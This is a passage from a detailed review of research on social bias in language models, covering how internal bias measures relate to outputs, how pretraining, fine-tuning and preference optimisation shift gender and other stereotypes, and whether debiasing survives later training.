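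However, they do not report removing a random direction for comparison, so some of the fall may have come from general disruption. The gender direction also comes partly from the words "she" and "he". Without it, a model may have trouble producing gendered words at all, and each additional neutral completion moves the output score towards 0. The experiment supports the claim that the model needs this direction to write in a gendered way, but it is less clear that the model uses it to retrieve stereotypes about particular professions.

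### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers next fine-tuned the three models to reduce gender bias. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and more than 12,000 examples adapted from existing datasets, including WinoBias, StereoSet and BBQ. The models' general abilities hardly changed. Llama's score on a broad knowledge test rose from 0.501 to 0.506, and its score for following instructions fell from 0.445 to 0.431.

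Llama's output score for electricians moved from −0.90 to −0.17. Polarisation for professions and sports fell nearly to the level of the controls, although the effect was weaker in Mistral.

The same score of −0.17 can come from 10 male and 50 neutral completions, where the model rarely specifies gender but makes the electrician male whenever it does, or from 25 female and 35 male completions, which are fairly balanced. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that completions became more neutral overall, so the model had at least partly learned to avoid gender. They chose not to distinguish neutral from balanced output because they define bias as a marked preference for one gender.

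Inside the model, the professions moved closer together along the gender direction, but their spread still exceeded the random baseline. They also stayed in the same order, and latent scores from the fine-tuned model correlated with the original model's outputs about as strongly as the original latent scores had. The paper's title is a little too strong, because fine-tuning reduced the encoded bias, though much of the pattern remained. These hidden associations can resurface in a fine-tuned model's outputs.

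The improvement carried over to one of two more realistic tasks. When Llama wrote short reading texts for people learning English, fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08. Before fine-tuning, one text introduced a librarian called Emily who "likes her job". Afterwards, the corresponding text described librarians in general and used "they".

Fine-tuning did not reduce the bias in bedtime stories. The model still wrote about a nurse called Emma and referred to her as "she". In these stories, the latent scores remained strongly correlated with the outputs, and removing the gender direction from the original model reduced the bias. Stories may have differed from reading texts because a story usually needs a character, which makes gendered pronouns harder to avoid, while a reading text can describe a profession in general, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

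This form of alignment was also narrow. The researchers took models that had already gone through their developers' post-training and added one round of supervised fine-tuning on bias datasets, so the results do not show how the original post-training affected the models' representations.

### How much the strong correlations show

Fourteen professions are a small sample, and several of them, such as nurse and electrician, are heavily stereotyped. A rank correlation can be high if a measure only separates such extremes. Suppose the latent scores correctly separated the four most "female" professions, the four most "male" ones and the six in between, but ordered the professions within each group at random. Spearman's correlation with the output scores would still average about 0.88. The high coefficients therefore show that the internal measure can sort professions roughly, but not that it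 can distinguish between, for example, a pharmacist and a vet.

The labels are another possible source of error. Bouchouchi and colleagues checked a sample by hand and were satisfied, but they give no error rate. They instructed the labelling model to ignore names, professions and stereotypes, and to count words such as "mother" and "father" as evidence of gender. One completion mentions the mother and father of the person in the prompt, whose own gender is unstated, and the labeller could mistake such words for evidence of that person's gender. Random mistakes would mostly weaken the correlation, but a tendency to label texts "female" whenever they mention a nurse would strengthen it. This is a particular risk when the labeller belongs to the same family as a model under test. The paper's main text and appendix also name different versions of the Llama labeller, which makes the labels harder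 to reproduce.

The internal and output measures are also very similar. The prompt "My friend is a nurse" ends with the profession, and the model's completion starts right after it. The researchers project the vector at that point onto a direction built from words such as "she" and "he", then check whether the completion contains such words. In the last layers, this vector directly determines the probabilities of the next token, so some agreement is almost unavoidable. The high correlation in early layers is harder to explain this way, but there the vector mostly reflects the word "nurse" itself, so the test resembles the older measures of word association.

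A completion about a friend who is a nurse counts as extrinsic bias because it is an output, but it doesn't affect whether anyone gets or keeps a job. The extrinsic task that Sivakumar and colleagues chose, working out whom a pronoun refers to, also differs from their intrinsic task mainly in the wording of the question. In both studies, using shared items removes accidental differences between the measures but also makes them more likely to agree. An equivalent test for the bank would compare the model's internal vectors for loan applications with its predictions of who will repay.

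### First names in real biographies

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a test. It took real biographies from Bias in Bios, without names or gendered pronouns, inserted a first name into each, and asked four language models to predict the person's occupation. Each of 470 names appeared in the same 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, for a total of about 3.6 million prompts per model. Any difference in accuracy between names must therefore come from the names themselves.

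They built a gender direction from nine pairs of words and checked that it captured the gender associated with a name. For Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier that used only a name's projection onto this direction was right 75 per cent of the time, the same as one that used the whole vector, compared with 47 per cent for a random direction. For Mistral 7B, accuracy was 68 per cent with the projection and 74 per cent with the whole vector.

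Occupations also influenced the representations of names. When a prompt described someone as a nurse, the vector for the person's name moved towards the female side. This shift was larger for names commonly used by both women and men than for strongly gendered names.

An and colleagues measured bias in the predictions by correlating how often a name belongs to a woman with the model's true-positive rate for that name. In Llama, this correlation was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors, so the model recognised dietitians more reliably when they had women's names and pastors more reliably when they had men's. For one dietitian's biography, the model answered "personal trainer" when the name was Hunter and "dietitian" when it was Bonnie.

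For the internal measure, they correlated each name's projection onto the gender direction with the probability the model gave the correct occupation. Across the 28 occupations, the Spearman correlation between the internal and output measures was 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral. The internal measure missed biased predictions about nurses and journalists, and indicated a bias for physicians and accountants that the predictions did not show.

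Even these moderate correlations may overstate how closely the internal measure is related to the model's outputs, because the measure includes the probability of the correct occupation, which is itself an output and largely determines whether the prediction is right. An auditor could use such a measure to decide which occupations to examine first, but not to conclude that the others are free of bias.

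### Encoded and expressed bias after alignment

*Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) compared models' internal vectors with their outputs for seven categories of stereotypes about women. The correlation was 0.55 for the chat version of LLaMA-2 (p = 0.0008) and 0.39 for BERT (p = 0.054), while the base version of LLaMA-2 gave inconsistent results. The paper therefore found closer agreement after alignment, which is training that steers a model towards the behaviour its developers want. Agreement should have weakened if alignment mainly taught models to withhold biased answers.

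The difference between 0.55 and 0.39 is not strong evidence in itself, because the p-values imply only about 34 and 25 data points, too few to show that the two correlations differ. The output tests also differed, since BERT filled in missing words and the LLaMA models continued short narratives. The comparison between the two versions of LLaMA-2 is more relevant. Perhaps the base model followed the prompts less reliably, which would have made its outputs a noisier measure of its associations.

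Other work finds that bias mitigation does change representations. In *A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models*, Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between gender words and occupation words in sentences such as "The firefighter is a man. The man is a firefighter." They compared the distributions of similarities for male and female words using a statistic that is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

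For stereotypically female occupations, this gap was 0.258 in the base version of LLaMA-2 and 0.151 in the chat version. For the term "HR", it was 0.260 in ordinary BERT and 0.129 in a version trained to reduce gender bias. In one LLaMA-2 comparison, the gap was larger in the chat version, at 0.084, than in the base version, at 0.049. The two LLaMA-2 versions differ in much more than their treatment of gender. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues also did not test whether the internal changes made decisions fairer. Their results are consistent with the partial reduction in encoded bias that Bouchouchi and colleagues found.

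*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that alignment changed the meaning that a model encoded. The study tested base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B for stereotypes that link Black people with guilt, weapons and other negative ideas. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". The share of biased answers fell from 49.6 per cent in the base model to 8.1 per cent in the aligned one. Implicit prompts asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The share of biased pairings, where 50 per cent would indicate no preference, rose from 64.1 per cent in the base model to 91.4 per cent in the aligned one.

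To find out why, the researchers took the 8-billion-parameter versions and copied the vectors for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question about whether a word refers to race or colour. Vectors from the base model produced no strong preference for either answer, while those from the aligned model produced a preference for colour. Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model does not treat the pairing task as being about race, so its training against racial bias has no effect there. In support of this, they found that inserting vectors from a text clearly about race reduced the aligned model's implicit bias from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

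The implicit score may not measure racial bias. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned 70-billion-parameter model scored 38.5 per cent, below the neutral point. The high score for "black" might therefore reflect colour symbolism. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever its source. On either interpretation, the aligned model differed from the base model in how it encoded the words as well as in its answers.

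Encoded and expressed bias can point in opposite directions. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models that process both images and text, using 60 generated pictures for each of 15 occupations. The pictures showed people whose gender was not visible. Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. When required to guess, the models called hairdressers male in 88 to 97 per cent of the pictures, although about 92 per cent of hairdressers in the United States are women.

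The internal measure compared the vectors for parts of each picture with the vectors for gendered words. For pictures of hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the vectors were closer to female words in the middle layers, but this association disappeared near the output. Male associations did not disappear in this way. Adding a female direction to the middle layers could change a "male" answer to "female", but adding a random vector of the same size did not.

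Alignment does not seem to have created this pattern, because one of the models, Qwen2-VL, showed a milder version of the same collapse before instruction tuning. The pattern also depended on the pictures. When the models received only the name of an occupation, the female association became stronger in the late layers, so the result may not apply to text-only systems.

The models' answers still partly followed the expected order. Makeup artists, nurses and preschool teachers received the most "female" guesses in all four models, even though most other occupations had shifted heavily towards "male". A rank correlation like the one Bouchouchi and colleagues used could detect the shared order but not the shift.

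## Following bias from the training data to the aligned model

A researcher who tests only a finished model cannot tell whether its bias came from the training text, from pretraining or from later tuning. Tracing the bias requires the training text and copies of the model saved during training, and most developers release neither.

The exceptions are a few model families built for research. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models with their training data, such as Dolma. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, comes with many saved checkpoints, including 154 for its 410-million-parameter model. PolyPythias repeats Pythia's training with different random seeds, which determine a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Studies of the two families had already examined how the frequency of gendered words and the choice of seed affect gender bias. *Tracing LLM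 Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to other kinds of bias and to the stages after pretraining.

Published model weights need checking before they are compared. Yahia and colleagues found that the weights of the released OLMo 2 1B base model bear almost no relation to those of the released instruction-tuned model. Anyone comparing the two would attribute to post-training differences it did not cause. The last midtraining checkpoint nearly matched the instruction-tuned model, with a typical similarity of 0.995 (1 means identical direction), so the researchers used that checkpoint as the starting point for their most detailed comparison.

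### From Dolma to OLMo's outputs

Thaler and colleagues applied their association score, the average distance from an even split, to Dolma and OLMo's outputs. In Dolma, only 28 of their 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85 per cent. For most occupations, the female share was lower in the corpus than in the US workforce.

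The three versions of OLMo 7B were the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that had also undergone direct preference optimisation (DPO). The prompts included 13 neutral, five flattering and five unflattering descriptions. Using four sampling settings and 50 responses for each combination produced just over three million texts.

| Source | Association score | Average change in women's share from Dolma (percentage points) |
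|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.25 | +27.1 |

The corpus and the final model had the same overall score, but the imbalance had reversed for many occupations. In architecture and engineering, Dolma's score was 0.31, meaning about 19 per cent of the gendered words were female. The final model's share was 51 points higher, at about 70 per cent. Its score of 0.20 suggests a modest reduction in bias but doesn't show that the imbalance had shifted from men to women.

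The shift was much smaller in manual jobs. Women's share rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. The model therefore kept some of the old stereotype, even though it wrote about women far more often overall. The published figures for the supervised model are less consistent. For engineering, the change in share implies about 40 per cent women, while the score of 0.01 implies about 50.

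Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplified the bias of its corpus. Its outputs followed the corpus closely across occupations, but the counting method could account for part of the amplification. They counted every gendered word in the corpus but discarded any response that mixed male and female words. Suppose each response contained two gendered words, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of being female. Nine per cent of responses would then be all female and 49 per cent all male. Once the mixed responses were discarded, women's share would be about 16 per cent, even though 30 per cent of the model's gendered words were female. The effect would be smaller in practice because real responses usually refer to the same person throughout.

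Another weakness is that the base and tuned models received different prompts. A request such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]" is more likely to produce a name and a life story than a fragment such as "The [occupation] works", so the prompt alone might change how often women appear. Within each model, the prompt and sampling setting together explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in gender, but no model received both types of prompt. The two tuned models received the same prompts, so the further rise from 10.5 to 27.1 points is better evidence of an effect of training than the change from the base model.

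Thaler and colleagues looked for a cause in the tuning data. In the supervised examples, 61 per cent of the gendered words near occupations were male. This is more balanced than Dolma, but imitating it would not make a model write mostly about women. In the preference data, the answers raters preferred had an average imbalance towards men of 12.8 per cent, against 20.4 per cent for the rejected answers. Because training uses the difference between the two sets, it could push a model towards women even though both favour men. Testing this would require retraining the model on altered preferences, which the researchers did not do.

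Thaler and colleagues first posted the study in 2024 and published it in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources, so its models are older than the publication date suggests.

### The same shift in a newer model

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in OLMo 3 7B. They tested the base model and the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final phase of reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Each model wrote short stories about fictional workers, with or without a university degree, in 15 occupations. For half of the 19,200 stories, the prompt left out the worker's gender, and another language model judged which gender the story implied. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time on stories where the researchers had specified the worker's gender.

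Compared with the base model, the odds that a character was female were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share of female characters from 50 to 76 per cent, or from 10 to 26 per cent, depending on the base model's share.

Occupation affected a character's gender far more than training stage did. The odds of a female character were about eight times as high for secretaries as for artists, and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters as for artists. Every tuned version wrote about women more often overall, but the most male-dominated occupations were still the least likely to have female characters.

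As in the earlier study, the base model received a different prompt, here a first-person description that ended with the opening of a story. The later checkpoints shared a prompt, but the increase between them was modest and their confidence intervals overlapped widely. The evidence that each stage added to the shift is therefore weaker than the steady rise in the figures suggests. The OLMo 3 base model also already over-represented women relative to their share of the US workforce for nearly all of the 84 occupations in a preliminary test, whereas the original OLMo 7B base model under-represented them.

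The supervised data did not explain the shift here either. Female words were 7.7 per cent more common than male ones overall, but mentions of the 15 occupations mostly referred to men.

Gadhia and colleagues also measured how much the content varied among stories whose prompt specified the worker's gender. In the base model, stories about women were more varied than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training increased the variety of stories about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. For women, the increase was 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and not statistically significant at the later checkpoints. Stories about women therefore became less varied than stories about men, which counting female characters would not reveal.

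### When stereotypes appear during pretraining

To find out when stereotypes first appear, Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints from OLMo 2, Pythia and related models. They used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 pairs and the part of StereoSet that varies a word within a sentence. For each pair, they divided each sentence's log-probability by its length and compared the two scores. The table gives the percentage of CrowS-Pairs items in which OLMo 2 1B gave the stereotypical sentence the higher score.

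| Checkpoint | Overall | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 20.7 |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9 | 59.7 | 55.5 | 34.2 |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 43.2 |
| End of pretraining | 59.7 | 64.7 | 59.4 | 43.2 |
| End of midtraining | 59.7 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 41.4 |
| After DPO | 59.9 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 43.2 |
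| Final model | 59.7 | 65.6 | 56.3 | 44.1 |

Yahia and colleagues report that bias emerges within the first 6.8 per cent of pretraining. Almost nine-tenths of the total rise in the overall score occurred by then, and about two-thirds occurred in the first 0.5 per cent. Midtraining and post-training hardly changed the overall score, but the scores for some categories moved in opposite directions. During post-training, the score for race fell by almost four points while the score for nationality rose by almost five.

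The untrained model's scores show why the usual neutral value of 50 can mislead. The model had random weights and had not been trained on any text about religion, yet it preferred the stereotype in only 21 per cent of the religion pairs. It gives every token roughly the same probability, so its preferences depend mainly on the form of the sentences, such as how many tokens a name takes up. The final score of 44 for religion is a rise of 23 points towards stereotypes from the untrained model, although it looks like a slight preference against them when compared with 50.

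If models learn stereotypes from word patterns in their training text, the strongest associations in that text should produce the strongest preferences. The researchers sampled the training text of OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B and calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI) for the words in each benchmark item. PMI compares how often words occur together with how often they would by chance, and the researchers counted words that occurred within 40 words of each other. They then correlated the difference in PMI between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions with the model's preference, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no positive correlation at the start of training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was positive and significant for both models and both benchmarks. In OLMo, it stayed fairly stable through midtraining and post-training.

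The study also found that, across OLMo's pretraining checkpoints, the bias score correlated with the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage, at 0.90 for CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 for StereoSet. This is weaker evidence than the comparison across items, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate over time, whether or not they have a common cause.

Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, which requires models to answer multiple-choice questions. Early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, even when shown five solved examples. Others strongly favoured one letter. BBQ distributes stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers about evenly across the three positions, so a model that always chose "A" would pick stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers equally often and get a bias score near 0. The smaller OLMo 2 models still favoured particular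 letters after post-training, so a low BBQ score for one of them could just mean that it cannot do the task.

### Different seeds and different data

A developer who trains a model once cannot tell how much of its bias score is due to chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed. The overall CrowS-Pairs score ranged from 48.8 to 52.8, a spread of 3.94 points. For physical appearance the spread was 19.44 points, from 45.8 to 65.3.

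The second figure is for appearance, a category with only 72 pairs, so the spread comes from 14 pairs. If each model's choice on each pair were an independent draw with the same average chance of a stereotype, the standard deviation between seeds would be about 5.8 points, close to the observed 5.9. Chance would therefore be enough to explain the spread, and it could easily produce a ten-point difference between two models in a category this small. Choosing the seed with the best score on one benchmark would not be a dependable remedy, because the seed with the CrowS-Pairs score closest to 50 was not the one with the StereoSet score closest to 50.

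To study the effect of the corpus, the researchers used DataDecide, a set of one-billion-parameter models that share a design but have different training data. Across the 25 data recipes, overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0 to 59.8. Removing the social media site Reddit from one corpus brought the gender score closer to 50 on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved the race score in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. Models trained separately on two corpora had StereoSet scores of 61.0 and 61.9, while a mixture of one part of the first corpus and three parts of the second scored 63.5, higher than either.

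Filtering for quality could raise or lower bias. The researchers compared two corpora with and without a filter that kept the top 10 per cent of documents. The filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for the other, but raised the StereoSet score for both. A strict filter for educational text lowered one corpus's CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2 to 52.0, the lowest of all, but lowered its StereoSet score by only two points.

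This comparison included only one training run per recipe. The spread between Pythia's seeds suggests that differences of two or three points could be due to chance, though the seven-point fall with the educational filter is harder to attribute to chance. A developer could use data selection to reduce bias, but would need to test each corpus, preferably with several seeds and more than one benchmark.

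### What post-training leaves in place

A model's score can stay stable even if the way it produces its preferences changes. Yahia and colleagues examined this process with activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. They used StereoSet pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy".

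1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences normally, and the researchers record its vectors and the difference between the two log-probabilities.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vector for "Italy", which weakens the model's information about the group.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one of the clean vectors at a chosen word and layer.

The result is the share of the lost preference that returns:

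recovery = (patched preference − corrupted preference) / (clean preference − corrupted preference)

A value of 1 means that the restored vector brings back the whole effect, and 0 means none of it. In OLMo 2 1B, restoring the vector for the group word at the first layer recovered 70 per cent of the lost gender preference before post-training and 69 per cent after it. The researchers then put clean vectors from the base model into the tuned one, and vice versa. At that position, the swap changed the recovery by at most 0.024 in OLMo, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 for gender, race and profession.

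These results support the conclusion that post-training mostly preserved how the models process the stereotypes in StereoSet. They would also be expected from models whose weights hardly changed. The three tuned models' typical similarity to their base versions ranged from 0.987 to 0.9999, and none had more than about 1.5 billion parameters. Heavier post-training of a larger model might change this processing more.

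Before post-training, OLMo's average gender preference was 0.241, and adding noise to the group word in the corrupted runs reduced it by only 0.096. About 60% of the preference remained even though the model had little information about which group the sentence described. Part of the benchmark's stereotype score may therefore reflect a preference for common words over rarer ones, although the noise may also have left some information about the group intact.

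Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, addressed the same question by swapping the tuning data of two models. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Most are not social biases, though the list includes stereotyping and favouring one's own group.

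The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, an older model from Google, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for every combination. Models tuned on the same data should have similar patterns of scores if the instruction data caused the biases, while models with the same base should if pretraining did. They compared the two groupings with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, and grouping by instruction data gave 0.028. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other people showed the same pattern.

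Pretraining therefore had more influence than the choice of instruction data, but the groups were only loose (0.104). OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than the training text. The experiment varied the instruction data, and its main design did not include preference optimisation.

### Harms to transgender and nonbinary people

An earlier study, *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024), found that tuning could make one form of bias much worse. It tested 16 models from the Pythia and original Llama families. Each model continued sentences in which a person discloses a gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier judged whether the continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often it found negative portrayals for transgender,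 nonbinary and other gender-diverse identities than for binary ones.

| Model | Base | Supervised only | DPO only | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO widened the gap in three of the four models, and more than tripled it in Llama 13B. DPO alone clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B and widened it in Llama 13B. The preference data came from datasets meant to make models helpful and harmless.

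A negative portrayal isn't always hostile. One continuation that the classifier marked as negative, in which a bigender person fears losing her job if her bosses find out, could be a sympathetic account of discrimination. But a model that turns ordinary introductions into stories of rejection and hardship mainly for one group is still treating that group differently. Ovalle and colleagues also surveyed 15 leading tuned models of the time and found that their developers' bias benchmarks covered binary gender but included little or nothing on other gender identities. These models are now several generations old, so the figures do not describe current assistants.

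### Large changes in stories, small changes in likelihoods

The results seem to conflict. Post-training greatly changed whom the OLMo models wrote about, but in Yahia and colleagues' tests it hardly changed which sentences the models gave a higher probability. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since post-training teaches a model how to answer requests and the likelihood tests contain none. They cannot explain all of it, because Ovalle and colleagues used the same unfinished sentences at every stage and still found large changes in the continuations.

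The scores also respond to different kinds of change. Both Thaler and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues found a general shift towards women, in stereotypically male and female jobs alike. CrowS-Pairs counts how often a model prefers the stereotypical sentence, so a general shift can leave its score unchanged. In a hypothetical test of 100 pairs, the stereotype concerns women in 50 and men in the other 50. A base model prefers the stereotype in 30 of the first group and 35 of the second, for a score of 65. After post-training, it prefers the sentence about women more often in both groups, and the counts become 37 and 28. The score is still 65, but the model now prefers the sentence about women in 59 pairs, up from 45.

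The experiments on encoded and expressed bias found that a model can also keep an association but express it less. A likelihood test has the model rank two prewritten sentences, including ones it would seldom produce. In free writing, the model can make an engineer female, leave out gender or avoid the subject, and post-training can change what it writes without reversing how it ranks the test sentences.

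These explanations fit the evidence, but none of the studies tested them directly. The work on gender and occupations used the first and third generations of OLMo, while Yahia and colleagues used the second, mostly at a smaller size. A direct test would apply both kinds of measure to the same checkpoints and occupations, and record which gender each preference favours and whether it matches a stereotype.

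## Reducing bias in the model and measuring the effect on decisions

Bias scores from before and after adaptation can rise and fall together even if the earlier bias doesn't cause the later bias, for instance when web text and a bank's lending records reflect the same history. To test whether the earlier bias contributes to the later bias, researchers can take two copies of a model, reduce the bias in one, and adapt both to the same task with the same data and settings. If the altered copy then treats women and men more equally than the other copy does, the alteration caused the improvement, unless the difference is due to chance variation between training runs.

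A method that reduces bias can also change how well a model works, so evaluations should report accuracy alongside fairness. For example, a classifier that approves every loan applicant has no gap in approval rates between groups, but it can't help a bank decide who should get a loan.

### Early experiments on language models

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether reductions in bias persist after later training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing its bias, replaced its final classification layer, and fine-tuned it on a second task without further bias reduction. For hate speech, they reduced bias by penalising the model for relying on words such as "Muslim". They measured this reliance by how much the prediction changed when the word was deleted.

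The table scores false positives on test sentences that mention particular groups. The score adds up how far each group's false-positive rate is from the overall rate, so lower is better. The posts come from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and each collection served as the first task when the other was the second.

| Second task | No first task | First task, no repair | First task with repair | Repair during the second task |
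|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Among the models that were not repaired during the second task, those repaired beforehand did best. However, most of their improvement came from training on another hate speech collection, with or without the repair. The repair itself accounts for a drop of 1.8 on Gab and 1.4 on Stormfront, which is within the variation between runs. Repairing the model during the second task worked far better, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend repairing it beforehand because developers could do this once and spare later users the work.

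Their experiment also leaves a gap in the argument about intrinsic bias, because they repaired a model's behaviour on an earlier task, whereas the bias transfer hypothesis concerns associations from pretraining. Steed and colleagues altered those associations directly, before fine-tuning RoBERTa to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. They added random noise to the model's word vectors, replaced all its weights with random ones, or applied Sent-debias, which here subtracted a gender direction from the word vectors.

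These changes greatly altered the early scores but had little effect on the later ones. At every strength of Sent-debias, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. Even a model with no pretraining learned almost the same pattern of gaps across occupations from the biographies alone (a correlation of 0.93).

In the unaltered model, early and late bias correlated across occupations, at 0.43. In a regression, the fine-tuning data appeared to explain most of this correlation. A 10 per cent rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in the true-positive rate for "she" biographies relative to "he" biographies. A reduction in early bias of the size Sent-debias achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent in that relative rate.

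Pretraining still affected bias when the task data contained no information about a group. The researchers deleted every mention of identity terms from the Wikipedia comments and trained again. The pretrained model's pattern of false alarms barely changed (a correlation of 0.93 with the original), and it labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. A model without pretraining lost the pattern (a correlation of 0.09). Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation also left the pretrained model's gender gaps almost unchanged.

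Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, questioned how Steed and colleagues had measured early bias. Steed and colleagues' score compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" beside an occupation. Sent-debias changes the model's output vectors, so it can make the two pronouns similarly likely while "surgeon" keeps its association with men. But Sent-debias still scored best when Tokpo and colleagues reversed the test by having the model predict the stereotyped word, so this objection may not change the result much.

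They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the vectors of female words from those of male words, then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". It predicted the expected gender for 78 per cent of these words in ordinary BERT and 76 per cent after Sent-debias. Its average confidence, measured as distance from an even guess, fell from 0.20 to 0.02. The gender signal was much weaker, but a later classifier could still use it.

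Tokpo and colleagues then compared reducing bias in the model with reducing bias in the task data. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds a copy of each training text with the gender words swapped, so "she is a surgeon" appears beside "he is a surgeon" with the same label. Developers can apply it to the pretraining text, the task data, or both. The table shows results for BERT on 14 occupations from Bias in Bios. The last two columns give the average change in the predicted probability when the researchers swapped the gender in a test biography.

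| Version of BERT | True-positive-rate gap | Gap with CDA on task data | Change after swap | Change after swap with CDA on task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.135 | 0.122 | 0.051 | 0.008 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.051 | 0.008 |
| Sent-debias | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| CDA in pretraining | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.047 | 0.007 |

Context-debias, which retrains the model to separate occupation words from gender words, did not reduce the gap, and the other two repairs barely reduced it. CDA on the task data had a larger effect, and using it at both stages gave the smallest gap. Tokpo and colleagues call the effect of CDA on the task data significant, but the gaps varied by 0.02 to 0.03 across their ten training and test splits, so even the best result is only modest evidence.

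The changes after swapping are much clearer. With CDA on the task data, the classifier almost stopped responding to gender words, yet most of the gap between real women and men remained. The biographies of women and men in the same occupation must differ in other ways that affect the predictions. A bank could see the same result if its model ignored the word "woman" but relied on part-time work or career breaks.

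### When fine-tuning overwrites inherited bias

Two studies of image classifiers reached different conclusions about whether fine-tuning data can remove bias from pretraining. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted an artificial bias by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a large training set. They then adapted the model to new tasks whose pictures contained no squares, but adding a square to a test picture still caused errors.

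They explain why with a simple linear classifier. It has weights w, and each training example has features x and a label y of 0 or 1. Training on one example changes the weights in proportion to

( σ(w · x) − y ) x

where σ converts the classifier's score into a probability. Every change is a multiple of x. If a feature is absent from every new example, its value in x is always 0, so no update touches its weight and the classifier keeps whatever it learned about that feature before. Deep networks are more complicated because their features share weights. Still, the argument fits what Steed and colleagues found when they deleted the identity terms, since the remaining comments could not teach the model that "gay" is harmless.

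Salman and colleagues next added yellow squares to the new task's pictures at random, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they trained the whole network, but did not fully remove it when they trained only the last layer and froze the rest. In a more realistic test, they pretrained a model on photographs in which most men were old and most women young. When they then trained only the last layer on a balanced set of faces, the model still linked men with old age.

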